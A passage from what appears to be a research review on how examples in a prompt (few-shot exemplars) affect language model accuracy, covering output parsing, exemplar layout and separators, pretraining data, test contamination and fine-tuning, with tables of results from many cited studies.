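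The team also blanked out parts of the exemplars, still using the uncorrected scoring. Scores fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", fell further when they replaced the working too, and returned to the zero-shot level when they removed the closing phrase "So the answer is". This supports the measurement claim, because even the closing phrase alone made answers easier to read. With corrected scoring, replacing half the words in the exemplars or shuffling them usually made little difference.

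Cheng and colleagues' own error counts cast doubt on their conclusion that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 92 wrong only without exemplars, 91 wrong only with them, and 91 wrong both times. Adding exemplars gained only one correct answer overall, but it changed whether the answer was right on 183 questions, or 14% of the test. Long and colleagues found that exemplars similarly corrected some errors and introduced others in classification. Even an irrelevant change to a prompt can alter some answers, so the 183 changes show only that Llama did not ignore the exemplars, not that it learned anything from them.

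This result also fits Llama's gain of more than ten points in Pushkin and colleagues' test, where the zero-shot prompt contained only the problem. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the zero-shot prompt already included an instruction to reason step by step, so the examples added little guidance.

### Invalid answers in classification

For many recent models, unreadable labels are too rare to explain much of the effect. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) had models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano rate responsibility and blame on a four-label scale. Across all models and prompts, 98.49% of outputs contained a usable label, so better formatting could add at most about 1.5 points to average accuracy.

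*NumPert* (2025) reports how often models gave invalid outputs when judging whether claims were true, with and without exemplars. Models that answered without written reasoning, including Llama 3.3 70B and even Llama 3.2 1B, produced no invalid outputs with either prompt. Among models that reasoned first, two exemplars cut DeepSeek-R1's invalid outputs from 6.98% to 1.12% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 3.29% to 1.55%. For DeepSeek-R1, the drop in invalid outputs could therefore account for a gain of up to about six points.

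Weaker models and other set-ups can produce more format errors for examples to fix. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), where models sorted security threats into categories, invalid outputs were more common among smaller models and when the prompt lacked the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Some invalid replies explained the categories without choosing one, and others were blank or incomplete.

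A clearer instruction can provide some of the same benefit as exemplars. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) found that chat models often began their answers with phrases such as "Sure!", and that specifying the answer format in zero-shot prompts narrowed the gap between them and prompts with four exemplars. On question-answering tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with these zero-shot prompts than with the original prompt and exemplars. Llama 2's chat models benefited less.

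Examples can also make answers harder to parse. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* used two parsers to score Llama 3.3 70B's labels for news items. The second failed to parse at most 2% of the replies.

| Exemplars | Unread by first parser | Macro-F1, first parser | Macro-F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
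| 5 | 76.0% | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.51 | 0.78 |

With five exemplars, the score falls by 0.54 under the first parser but only by 0.12 under the second. The model apparently became wordier even though the exemplars contained only bare labels, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were following their format.

Under the second parser the score still falls by 0.27 with two exemplars. The paper treats this as a real loss of accuracy, but some of it may still come from misread replies. The paper says the first parser missed labels inside longer sentences, but the printed code would have found them. The software also cut replies off after 20 tokens, which could remove a label at the end of an explanation. The second parser takes the first class name it finds, so it would count a cut-off explanation that mentions "business" in passing as "Business".

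### When the output cannot be invalid

Constrained output, in which the software allows only the permitted labels, eliminates unreadable answers, but weaker methods may not. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) used a tool to control the output structure, but some open models still added explanations in up to 10% of cases, which the study counted as errors.

Examples in the prompt still matter when the answer format is strictly limited. Qiu and colleagues' edited film reviews misled Llama 2 7B even though the software accepted only the two labels as answers.

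Restricting a model's output to the allowed labels can hide a format problem. If the model is about to write "The answer is" and the software accepts only a label, it has to choose one before it normally would, and the result looks like poor judgement. Label probabilities also depend on how the experimenter handles the length of the labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot macro-F1 on the news topics of AG News was 58.5 with raw probabilities and 17.7 with probabilities adjusted for length. On DBpedia, the adjustment raised the score from 36.8 to 57.6. The apparent benefit of examples could therefore vary by tens of points depending on which baseline a study used.

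A model can answer in the right format and still lack information it needs to classify correctly. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the methods of 24 published papers with zero-shot "typed decision models" and listed the main causes wherever a model called Jev fell short. One cause was that the prompt did not state the conventions people had used to label the data. Another was a list of 100 or more labels, or of codes whose names do not reveal their meaning. Examples in the prompt can supply information about both the conventions and the labels, although for some of the datasets, stating the convention in the question was enough to recover accuracy.

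### One message or several chat turns

A prompt can put the examples in the same message as the query, or it can present each one as an earlier exchange in which the user sends the text and the model replies with the label. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared the two layouts on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. They used the same two examples throughout and took the option letter with the highest score as the answer, so every answer was a valid option. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four wordings of the instruction.

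| Model | Zero-shot | Two exemplars in one message | The same two as chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.3 | 33.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.4 | 53.6 | 73.2 |
| Falcon3 3B | 86.5 | 87.8 | 88.1 |

In three of the four models, whether examples help or hurt depends on their layout. Llama 3.2 3B's average loss comes largely from one wording, where its accuracy fell from 88.2% to 36.6%. When the examples were presented as chat turns, it scored about 89% with every wording.

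The exemplars had the same content in both layouts, so their content cannot have caused these losses. The single-message layout may have damaged the models' judgement, or it may only have made them likely to begin with something other than an option letter. In that case, the scores of the letters would be a poor guide to the answer the models would have written. Llama 3.2 3B also did badly with exemplars in both studies of software requirements. Repeating those tests with chat turns would be an easy way to find out whether layout was the cause.

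Other models are less sensitive to layout. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) had 12 models classify the purpose of citations in research papers, using many combinations of prompt and settings. Among the best 5% of these combinations that included examples, 51% presented the examples as chat turns and 49% put them in the system prompt, the opening message that sets out the task. These figures cover only the most successful combinations, so they are little evidence about models that one layout harms.

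The exemplars' position relative to the query matters too. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) placed the same five exemplars at the start or end of the system prompt, or before or after the query in the user's message. Averaged over ten models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy was about 69% in all three positions before the query but only 45% after it. The zero-shot average was 34%, little better than guessing, although several of the models had about 70 billion parameters. Such a low score suggests that many zero-shot replies were in the wrong form, so the 35-point gain from putting exemplars before the query probably overstates how much they improved the models' judgement.

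On AG News, position changed up to 45.5% of the predictions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models were generally more stable.

### Separators and label wording

Even the character between two exemplars can change a model's score. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as separators, with the exemplars and the query in one message. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". Llama 3.1 70B was no less sensitive than the 8B model.

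The team also tested classification, using bank customers' questions from Banking77 with the labels replaced by codes such as "class_00". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the exemplars. The codes have no meaning, so the model can learn what they stand for only from the exemplars, and a space does little to show where one exemplar ends and the next begins. Format therefore affects how well the model can use the information in the prompt, as well as how readable its output is.

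Telling the model which separator the prompt used raised average accuracy in every comparison, by 1.5 to 28 points. Line breaks worked well across the three model families.

How a prompt presents the labels can matter more than how it lays out the exemplars. Koloveas and colleagues first ended each query with "Class:", but some models did not reply with just a label. The researchers then listed the possible labels as multiple-choice options after each citation. This version accounted for 93% of the most successful combinations, and neither exemplar layout was favored nearly as strongly.

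### What developers recommend

Developers' advice partly reflects these findings. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. It recommends three to five examples that resemble the real use, vary enough to avoid suggesting unintended patterns, and sit inside tags that separate them from the instructions. In its 2024 guide, Anthropic suggested the same number but also said that more examples meant better performance. The newer advice on examples omits that claim.

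OpenAI advises users to start without examples, then add a couple, and fine-tune the model only if neither works. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* adds that reasoning models may need different prompts from its other models. Logic, a software company, quotes OpenAI's guide to reasoning models as saying that these models often do well without examples, so users should first try a prompt with none.

DeepSeek gives the most negative advice. Its documentation for DeepSeek-R1, as quoted by the website Datbot, says that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". The classification results don't support such a general claim. In McLaren and colleagues' test on political texts, R1 gained more from examples on average than any of the other five models, and in *NumPert* two examples removed most of R1's invalid answers.

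## Explanations from pretraining data

Researchers often explain a model's results by its pretraining text, the data used in the stage that produces a base model. Purkayastha and colleagues offer two such explanations for their results on peer reviews. With an exemplar in the prompt, Qwen identified the type of lazy thinking more accurately than any other model, which they think is likely due to multilingual data and careful filtering. SciTülu scored highest at deciding whether a passage was lazy thinking, which they think is possibly because it was trained on scientific text.

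### Why finished models cannot settle the question

Both explanations concern the highest score, not the largest gain from the exemplar. When a program checked the answers for the exact label, the exemplar raised Qwen's fine-grained accuracy on the 50 passages by 2.2 points, the fifth-largest gain among the seven models. When GPT-3.5 judged the answers instead, Qwen gained 12 points, more than any other model.

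Qwen's lead was also narrow. It scored 31.1% with the exemplar, against 30.0% for Mistral and Yi, a difference of about half a passage. On another set of 50 passages, without exemplars, Qwen scored 22.7% and Yi 37.6%. Qwen's pretraining data was the same both times, so it cannot explain why Qwen fell behind Yi.

SciTülu's scientific training came from SciRIFF and Tülu, two collections of instructions with answers. Purkayastha and colleagues use the same collections to fine-tune other models, so this explanation is about fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

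Even if one model clearly led, the comparison would not show why. The seven models differ in size, architecture, vocabulary, languages, amount of text and later training. After further tuning, Qwen leads Gemma and Yi leads Mistral. The paper attributes the first lead to multilingual data and the second to a larger vocabulary. Either explanation may be true, but with more differences than models, some feature will fit any ranking. Isolating the effect of data requires training models that differ only in their data.

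It also matters what "high-quality data" means. The phrase can refer to at least three properties:

- filtering: the developer has removed spam, duplicates and badly written pages
- domain match: the text resembles the texts that the model will later classify
- structure: earlier parts of a document help to predict later parts, as exemplars help to predict a label

A well-filtered encyclopedia could match the domain of a task and still contain little of the structure that teaches a model to use exemplars.

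### One model design, different bodies of text

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, trained versions of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model similar to GPT-3, on different parts of its usual training text. Each version had 1.3 billion parameters and the same vocabulary. All but the encyclopedia model trained for the same number of steps, which covered 150 billion tokens and repeated the smaller corpora several times. The team stopped training the encyclopedia model early because it had begun to overfit.

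The table shows results, zero-shot and with 70 exemplars, on two tasks: classifying film reviews under two labels and news headlines under seven topics. Always giving the most common label would score 50.4 on the reviews and 8.3 on the headlines.

| Pretraining text | Billions of tokens | Film reviews, accuracy | News headlines, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 150 | 61.7 → 84.6 | 42.8 → 59.6 |
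| Blogs | 150 | 75.3 → 83.5 | 49.3 → 60.7 |
| Online communities | 82.5 | 69.4 → 57.8 | 38.1 → 11.0 |
| News | 73.1 | 55.0 → 50.7 | 48.0 → 14.4 |
| Comments | 40.7 | 57.7 → 79.8 | 32.5 → 36.2 |
| Questions and answers | 27.0 | 65.4 → 54.7 | 36.1 → 9.2 |
| Five public datasets | 5.9 | 72.5 → 69.9 | 35.3 → 43.3 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 43.0 → 53.8 | 30.2 → 28.0 |

On both tasks, exemplars help the models trained on the full mixture, blogs, or comments. They lower the scores of the models trained on community posts, news, or questions and answers by up to 34 points. The software picked whichever permitted label was more probable, so unreadable answers cannot explain the losses. Pretraining text alone can therefore determine whether the same exemplars help or hurt a model of the same design.

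Several of the low scores are close to what a model would get by repeating one label. A bias towards certain labels, like the one Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, may be part of the cause, but the scores do not show which labels the models gave.

The amount of text mattered less than its source. When the team cut the full mixture from 150 to 56 billion tokens, few-shot accuracy on the reviews hardly changed and F1 on the headlines fell to 51.9. With 6 billion tokens, the scores were 74.7 and 30.2, still far better than the 54.2 and 8.2 of a model trained on 150 billion tokens of community posts and news. At 27 billion tokens each, the blog model scored 80.3% on the reviews, while the community and news models scored about 50%.

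Combining two unhelpful sources could also produce a model that benefits from exemplars. The community model and the question-and-answer model each lost accuracy with exemplars, but a model trained on both kinds of text gained 17 points on the reviews and 12 on the headlines. Shin and colleagues suggest that varied text teaches a model many prediction tasks, which prepares it for new ones in a prompt. Variety alone is not enough, though, because the model trained on community posts and news lost 13 points on the reviews and 39 on the headlines.

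### Domain match and filtering

Pretraining on text from the task's domain helped models classify without exemplars more than it helped them classify with exemplars. The model trained only on news was the second best of the single-source models at sorting headlines without exemplars, but one of the worst with them. When Shin and colleagues added news to a mixture of encyclopedias and questions and answers, the zero-shot score on headlines rose from 37.7 to 51.9, but the few-shot score fell from 42.8 to 27.5. A user who tested only the model with news added would find that exemplars nearly halve its score, and might wrongly conclude that it had learned little about news.

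The peer-review results also suggest that pretraining on text from a domain isn't always enough for a model to classify that text well. Purkayastha and colleagues think their models had probably been trained on peer reviews, yet the models struggled to name the kind of lazy thinking without examples in the prompt.

The HyperCLOVA experiment does not test filtering, because all the corpora came from one collection that had already been cleaned and deduplicated in the same way. But it does cast doubt on the common practice of judging training text by the perplexity of the resulting model. The community model had the second-best perplexity of the single-source models but failed to use exemplars. The model trained on five small public datasets had much worse perplexity but did better with exemplars on both tasks.

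These results come from small Korean base models, and developers now train on mixtures much broader than a single source, so the losses in the table can't be used to predict those of a current model. The experiment shows that pretraining data can reverse the effect of examples in the prompt, but it doesn't show that data explains the difference between Qwen and Llama.

### Bursts and rare items

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of text lead a model to use the examples in its prompt. They worked with images, where they could control every property of the data. They trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by a number as its label. Each sequence had eight such pairs and then one more character, which the model had to label.

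A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the model could succeed in two ways. It could memorise the label, or it could find the same character earlier in the sequence and repeat its label. The team then tested the two abilities separately:

1. To test the use of exemplars, they showed four examples each of two characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Only the sequence could reveal the answer.
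2. To test memory, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the rest of the sequence. Only the weights could supply the answer.

In some training sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight pairs. Chan and colleagues call such sequences bursty. Ordinary text is also bursty, since a rare name that appears once in an article is likely to appear again soon. Models trained on a larger number of bursty sequences were better at using exemplars and worse at recalling labels.

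Making items rarer had a similar effect. With 90% of the sequences bursty, raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 made the models better at using exemplars and worse at classifying from memory. Each character appeared less often, so memorising it was less useful. The models also used exemplars more when each character had several possible labels and its label stayed the same within a sequence but could change between sequences.

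The two abilities competed as long as all characters were equally common. Both survived when the frequencies followed a skewed pattern called a Zipfian distribution:

frequency of the character with rank r ∝ 1 / rˢ

With s = 0, all characters are equally common. With s = 1, the tenth most common character appears one tenth as often as the most common. Near s = 1, roughly the skew of word frequencies in many languages, the models memorised the common characters and still used exemplars to classify new ones.

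This plausibly explains why ordinary language teaches both skills, and why two bodies of text might teach them in different proportions. A model that relied on memory would ignore the examples in its prompt and gain nothing from them. Reliance on memory would therefore not explain the results for the HyperCLOVA models, whose answers changed a great deal and became worse.

### Parallel phrases in ordinary text

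Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for useful structure in real text. Web pages rarely list solved classification problems, but they often contain phrases that follow the same pattern. A medical article might mention mortality rates "in 2015" and, some lines later, infant mortality "in 2013". The first phrase helps a reader expect a year at the end of the second. The researchers call such a pair a parallel structure.

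To find these pairs automatically, they used GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They trained it for one small step on earlier phrases in a passage and measured whether it became better at predicting the last token of a later one:

strength = log P(last token, after the step) − log P(last token, before the step)

A large value means that learning one phrase helps with the other, so the two probably follow the same pattern. The phrases in the detected pairs were 343 tokens apart on average, about as far apart as exemplars in a long prompt.

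The team then broke the strongest pairs by replacing the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on this damaged text. For comparison, they trained other copies on clean text and on text with the same number of random replacements elsewhere. They tested the models on nine simple tasks with 64 to 128 exemplars. The table shows results for the largest model, in points above random guessing.

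| Text used for further pretraining | Average of nine tasks | Synonym or antonym? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.7 | 30.5 |
| Random tokens replaced | 41.2 | 30.2 |
| Parallel structures broken | 24.0 | 19.1 |

Across the four model sizes, breaking parallel structures cut the score by 51%, while random replacements cut it by 1.5%. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task, accuracy was nearly the same after either change, so the models had not become worse at the tasks themselves.

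Earlier work had linked exact repetition, one form of parallel structure, to copying and induction heads. When the team left repeated phrases intact and broke only other parallel structures, the score still fell by 38%. Accuracy fell sharply even on a task that only required copying the input. Text in which different words follow a shared pattern therefore seems to teach models something that repetition alone does not.

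Simply having fewer parallel structures might do less harm than the damaged text did, because the random tokens stood exactly where a pattern would have continued and so taught the models that patterns are unreliable. The tests also did not compare few-shot with zero-shot scores, and the largest model had only about 1.6 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues did not measure how common parallel structures are in different sources, so we cannot tell from their results whether such structures explain why blogs worked better than news in the Korean experiment.

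### How leaked test items change the measured effect

Another possible explanation is contamination, where a model's training data contained the test. The model's scores then partly reflect memorization, and examples in the prompt may appear to help or hurt classification when they only change how much memorized material the model reproduces.

*ArcMMLU* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Chinese multiple-choice questions about library and information science, and some did worse with exemplars. Five exemplars lowered ChatGLM-6B's accuracy from 44.2% to 39.7% but raised XVERSE-13B's from 56.7% to 62.3%. The team suggested that ChatGLM-6B may be too weak to use exemplars, or that it may have seen similar questions in training and do best when they appear in the familiar zero-shot form.

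They tested neither cause. ChatGLM-6B had the lowest zero-shot score of all 14 models, and it would probably have scored higher if it had memorised many of the answers. The simpler explanation seems to be that the model is weak, although a weak model could also have seen part of a test.

Contamination does not always favour the zero-shot score. Let c₀ be the share of queries that a model answers correctly from memory without exemplars, and c₊ the share with them. Let a₀ and a₊ be its accuracy on the remaining queries. Then

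zero-shot score = c₀ + (1 − c₀) × a₀

few-shot score = c₊ + (1 − c₊) × a₊

Suppose that exemplars truly raise accuracy from 60% to 66%, and that the model can recall 40% of the answers under some conditions.

| When the model recalls answers | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 |
| With and without exemplars | 76.0 | 79.6 | +3.6 |
| Only without exemplars | 76.0 | 66.0 | −10.0 |
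| Only with exemplars | 60.0 | 79.6 | +19.6 |

A model that saw each test question by itself in training might recall the answers only when the prompt has no exemplars. A model that saw whole test files might recall them only when the prompt has exemplars, because several solved items in a row resemble those files. If a model recalls the answers equally well in both cases, both scores rise and the measured gain from exemplars shrinks.

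Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish leaked test items from other solved examples of the same task, such as the labelled reviews that come with a test set, which may also be in the training data and are a less obvious problem. A model can learn the rule from these examples without having seen any of the test questions. In the terms used earlier, it then has stronger prior odds, so exemplars add less. Its "zero-shot" score is then misleading, because it has already seen solved cases.

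### Evidence from dates and from recited tests

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models from 2020 to 2023 on 16 classification tasks. For each model and task, they checked whether the task's data had appeared before or after the developer collected the model's training text. On data that had appeared before, models were much more likely to beat the majority baseline, which is the score for always giving the most common label. When the training text could not have included the task's data, models rarely beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, with or without examples in the prompt.

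To check whether the newer tasks were harder, the team looked at how well fine-tuned models did on each task and found no relation between those scores and the release dates. Release dates are still indirect evidence, because older tasks may also resemble common web text more closely.

A direct search of training data gave mixed results. Li and Flanigan looked for solved examples in the instructions used to tune Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built from LLaMA. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of the film-review task SST-2, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. But it also scored 24.2 points higher on CREPE, a task with no examples in Alpaca's data, so tuning evidently changes scores for reasons other than exposure to solved examples.

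The main result also does not generalise to every new task. Purkayastha and colleagues made their own labels for the peer reviews and published them in 2025, after the release of the models they tested, so the models could have seen the reviews but not the labels. Adding one exemplar still raised coarse accuracy in all seven models on the larger splits, and six ended well above the majority baseline. Exemplars can therefore help where a model cannot have memorised the answers.

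Contamination has now been documented. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave four base models a few exemplars and a test question, then let them continue writing after their answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. After one algebra question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next three in their original order, with options and correct answers.

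The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer. The table shows the share of items leaked in three of the 20 tests and the average score over all 20. In the last column, every leaked item counts as wrong.

| Base model | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (OpenBookQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average score | Leaked items counted as wrong |
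|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The correction drops ERNIE from first place to last. It is severe, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But the strict rule misses items a model has only partly memorised.

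Without a zero-shot comparison, we cannot tell how much the exemplars helped. They came from the same kind of test and may have prompted the recitation, which would make their benefit look larger than it is, but the test question alone might also have prompted it. The 20 tests do not include ordinary text classification, so leaked items cannot yet account for the gains and losses in earlier sections. The results do show that two base models from the same period can differ greatly in how much of a test they have memorised.

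### When exemplars fail to change a model's idea of a category

Pretraining can also leave a model with a fixed idea of what a label means. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this with "toxic" comments, which datasets define differently. One dataset counts only attacks on groups such as ethnic minorities, while another counts any disruptive behaviour in an online game. The researchers gave nine instruction-tuned models only the category's name, then added the dataset's definition, four examples or both.

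Adding a definition, exemplars or both to the name made little difference on average. Across the five main datasets, accuracy was 80.3% with the name alone, 82.0% with the definition, 81.5% with exemplars and 81.6% with both. Exemplars raised accuracy for eight of the nine models, with the largest gain for Mistral Small (2.8 points), and lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B, from 76.7% to 75.3%.

Casanova and colleagues also found that changing the prompt corrected a previously wrong answer in 34.8% of trials. The number of trials implies eight prompts per error, but only five kinds of prompt contained correct information, so the figure seems to include some prompts with a deliberately mismatched definition. The result is clearer for two other tasks, irony and subjectivity, where exemplars alone corrected 45.0% of 3,052 errors. With two labels, guessing at random would correct half of these errors,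 but it would also make half of the right answers wrong.

Here too, many answers can change even when the net gain is small. Suppose a model labels 803 of 1,000 comments correctly without exemplars. If exemplars correct 35% of the 197 errors, the model gains 69 right answers. For its accuracy with exemplars to be 81.5%, it must also get 57 comments wrong that it had labeled correctly without them.

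A model's confident errors were the hardest to correct. Added information corrected about half of the errors for which the model had rated its confidence between 60% and 70%, but only a fifth of those above 90%. This is consistent with exemplars shifting a model's prior odds.

The team asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a comment toxic, then used six text-comparison models to score how close the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Closer explanations went with higher accuracy after the team removed average differences between datasets (correlation 0.41 without exemplars, 0.62 with them). The correlation did not fall when exemplars were added, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. If four exemplars were enough to teach every model the dataset's definition, it should have fallen, because the models' initial ideas of toxicity would have mattered less.

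The same study gives some evidence that contamination does not explain these differences. The team showed each model the first 40% of a comment and measured how closely it reproduced the rest. Models that reproduced more text were not more accurate on the same dataset. This test detects memorised comments but not memorised labels, so it does not rule out every form of contamination.

A written definition can substantially change which comments a model puts in a category, even if it often fails to correct the ones the model gets wrong. The models changed 23% of the answers they had given with the category's name alone when the prompt included a narrow definition from a dataset of hateful tweets, and 11% when it included the correct definition.

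Casanova and colleagues cannot say where the fixed ideas came from. Every model in the study had gone through pretraining and instruction tuning, and could have learned what "toxic" means in either stage. Researchers would have to compare base models with their tuned versions to separate the effects of the two stages.

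## Explanations from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is any training that follows pretraining. It can turn a base model into an instruction-tuned or reasoning model, or fit a model to a single task. Three different claims link it to the effect of exemplars:

- Fine-tuning makes exemplars unnecessary, because the model already knows how to carry out a request.
- Fine-tuning on prompts without exemplars makes them unfamiliar, so the model handles them badly.
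- Fine-tuning on prompts with exemplars teaches the model to use them.

Each explanation could be true of some models. Support for the first comes mostly from comparing released models, which differ in many ways. The evidence on the other two is better because researchers have changed the training prompts of a single model and measured the result.

### Base models and their tuned versions

*FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that take images as well as text. Each question has two to four possible answers and tests a skill such as counting objects or recognising an action. For three of the models, the study tested both a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table gives accuracy in percent, first zero-shot and then with four randomly chosen exemplars.

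| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 18.4 → 62.2 | 65.5 → 68.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 36.2 → 79.1 | 76.0 → 80.2 |
| xGen-MM 4B | 15.8 → 38.4 | 70.0 → 68.8 |

Exemplars raise the base models' scores by 23 to 44 points but the tuned models' scores by at most four. With four exemplars, the base Qwen2-VL 7B scores higher than the tuned version does with none. (The paper's table lists the tuned 7B model as 2B, apparently by mistake.)

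Much of the gain from tuning probably came from learning the answer format. Guessing would score at least 25%, but two of the base models scored below 20% without examples in the prompt. The scoring program searched each reply for an answer, and a base model may continue the prompt without giving one.

Examples in the prompt still affected the tuned models. Scores rose for 11 of the 23 tuned models, fell for 11 and stayed the same for one. The average change was only +0.4 points, but changes ranged from −6.7 for the larger LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave to +7.3 for one version of InternVL3 8B. The test has 3,250 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain changes that large. Another tuned version of InternVL3 8B scored ten points higher than that one without examples, and adding them did not improve its score.

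The base and tuned versions of a model share most of their pretraining, which makes them easier to compare than models from different families. But developers change many things during tuning, including the tasks, the prompt format and the feedback, so comparing the two versions cannot show which change reduced the need for examples in the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on the task itself

A more direct test is to fine-tune one model in stages and measure how the effect of exemplars changes. In *Prompt Optimization with EASE*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the chat model Vicuna with three tasks: picking out the animals in a list of words, judging how similar two sentences are, and counting objects. They compared keeping the best of many random lists of exemplars with EASE, which trained a small neural network to predict which lists would score well and then tried the promising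 ones.

Before fine-tuning, the lists that EASE found scored about 3 to 10 points higher than the best random ones. This advantage shrank to zero as Vicuna trained on each task. Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of exemplars matters less as a model learns more about the task.

This does not show that exemplars became unnecessary, because both methods used them. The two kinds of list might have helped equally or hurt equally. The advantage could also have disappeared because both scores approached 100%, which would leave little room for a better list to improve the score.

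The team's tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, without any fine-tuning, fit the same conclusion. On ordinary sentiment labels, both methods found lists that scored 100%. When the team switched the names of news topics, so that world news counted as "Sports" and sports news as "Business", EASE scored 50% and the best random list 40%. Judging by the steps between scores, each test probably had only about 20 queries, so this gap may be just two answers.

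### A model that trained without exemplars

A model fine-tuned only on prompts without examples may handle examples badly later. The T0 models are a good test case. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, built them by fine-tuning T5, a Google language model, on dozens of datasets. Each training prompt presented one item from a dataset as a request, such as asking whether two questions are duplicates. The paper contrasts these prompts with another team's, which included labelled examples.

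Özyurt, Arkhmammadova and Yuret (2025), in *Locations of Characters in Narratives*, tested T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, on question answering rather than classification. The model had to say where a character was at a given point in a story by Hans Christian Andersen. The exemplars were either passages from other Andersen stories or single sentences such as "Eric journeyed to the library", each with a question and an answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one. The scores with exemplars are averages over 50 runs.

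| Number of exemplars | Story passages | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 42.5 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 49.0 |
| 14 | 0.8 | not tested |

With story passages, accuracy fell from 14.5% with one exemplar to 0.8% with 14. A looser matching rule gave the same pattern, so small differences in wording are not the cause. However, the prompt could hold only 1,024 tokens, which Özyurt and colleagues divided equally among the exemplars and the query. With 14 exemplars, the query's passage had only about 68 tokens, which they suspect was too few for the model to work out the answer.

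Short passages cannot easily explain the first drop, from 38.6% to 14.5%. With one exemplar, the query's passage still had about 512 tokens. It ended just after the text that showed where the character was, so the answer was often near the end. A simple program that chose the location nearest to the character's last mention was right 54% of the time.

The single-sentence exemplars are better evidence that unfamiliarity hurt T0++. They average only 11 tokens and leave almost all of the query's passage intact, yet adding one lowered accuracy by 14 points. But T0++ did better with three or more than with none, and with six it gained almost 11 points. It could evidently use exemplars even though its training had focused on prompts without them, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation.

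The model may also have confused one story with another. In a separate test, adding the sentence "John went into the kitchen" to the query's passage lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 40.2%, and a long exemplar contains many more irrelevant people and places than that one sentence. To separate these causes, the team would have to shorten the query's passage without adding exemplars, and give the exemplars to a copy of the model that had been trained with them.

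### Changing only the training prompts

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter T5 model on more than 1,800 tasks, using some prompts with exemplars and some without. They trained another copy without the exemplar prompts. The table gives zero-shot scores first, then scores with exemplars.

| Test | Trained on both kinds of prompt | Trained without exemplar prompts |
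|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks included in the training | 73.8 → 74.8 | 72.5 → 62.2 |
| MMLU exam questions | 50.3 → 52.4 | 47.3 → 38.7 |
| Five tasks with written reasoning | 35.8 → 34.1 | 38.9 → 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 23 difficult tasks | 26.2 → 39.3 | 27.6 → 30.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning | 33.9 → 35.2 | 18.6 → 23.3 |

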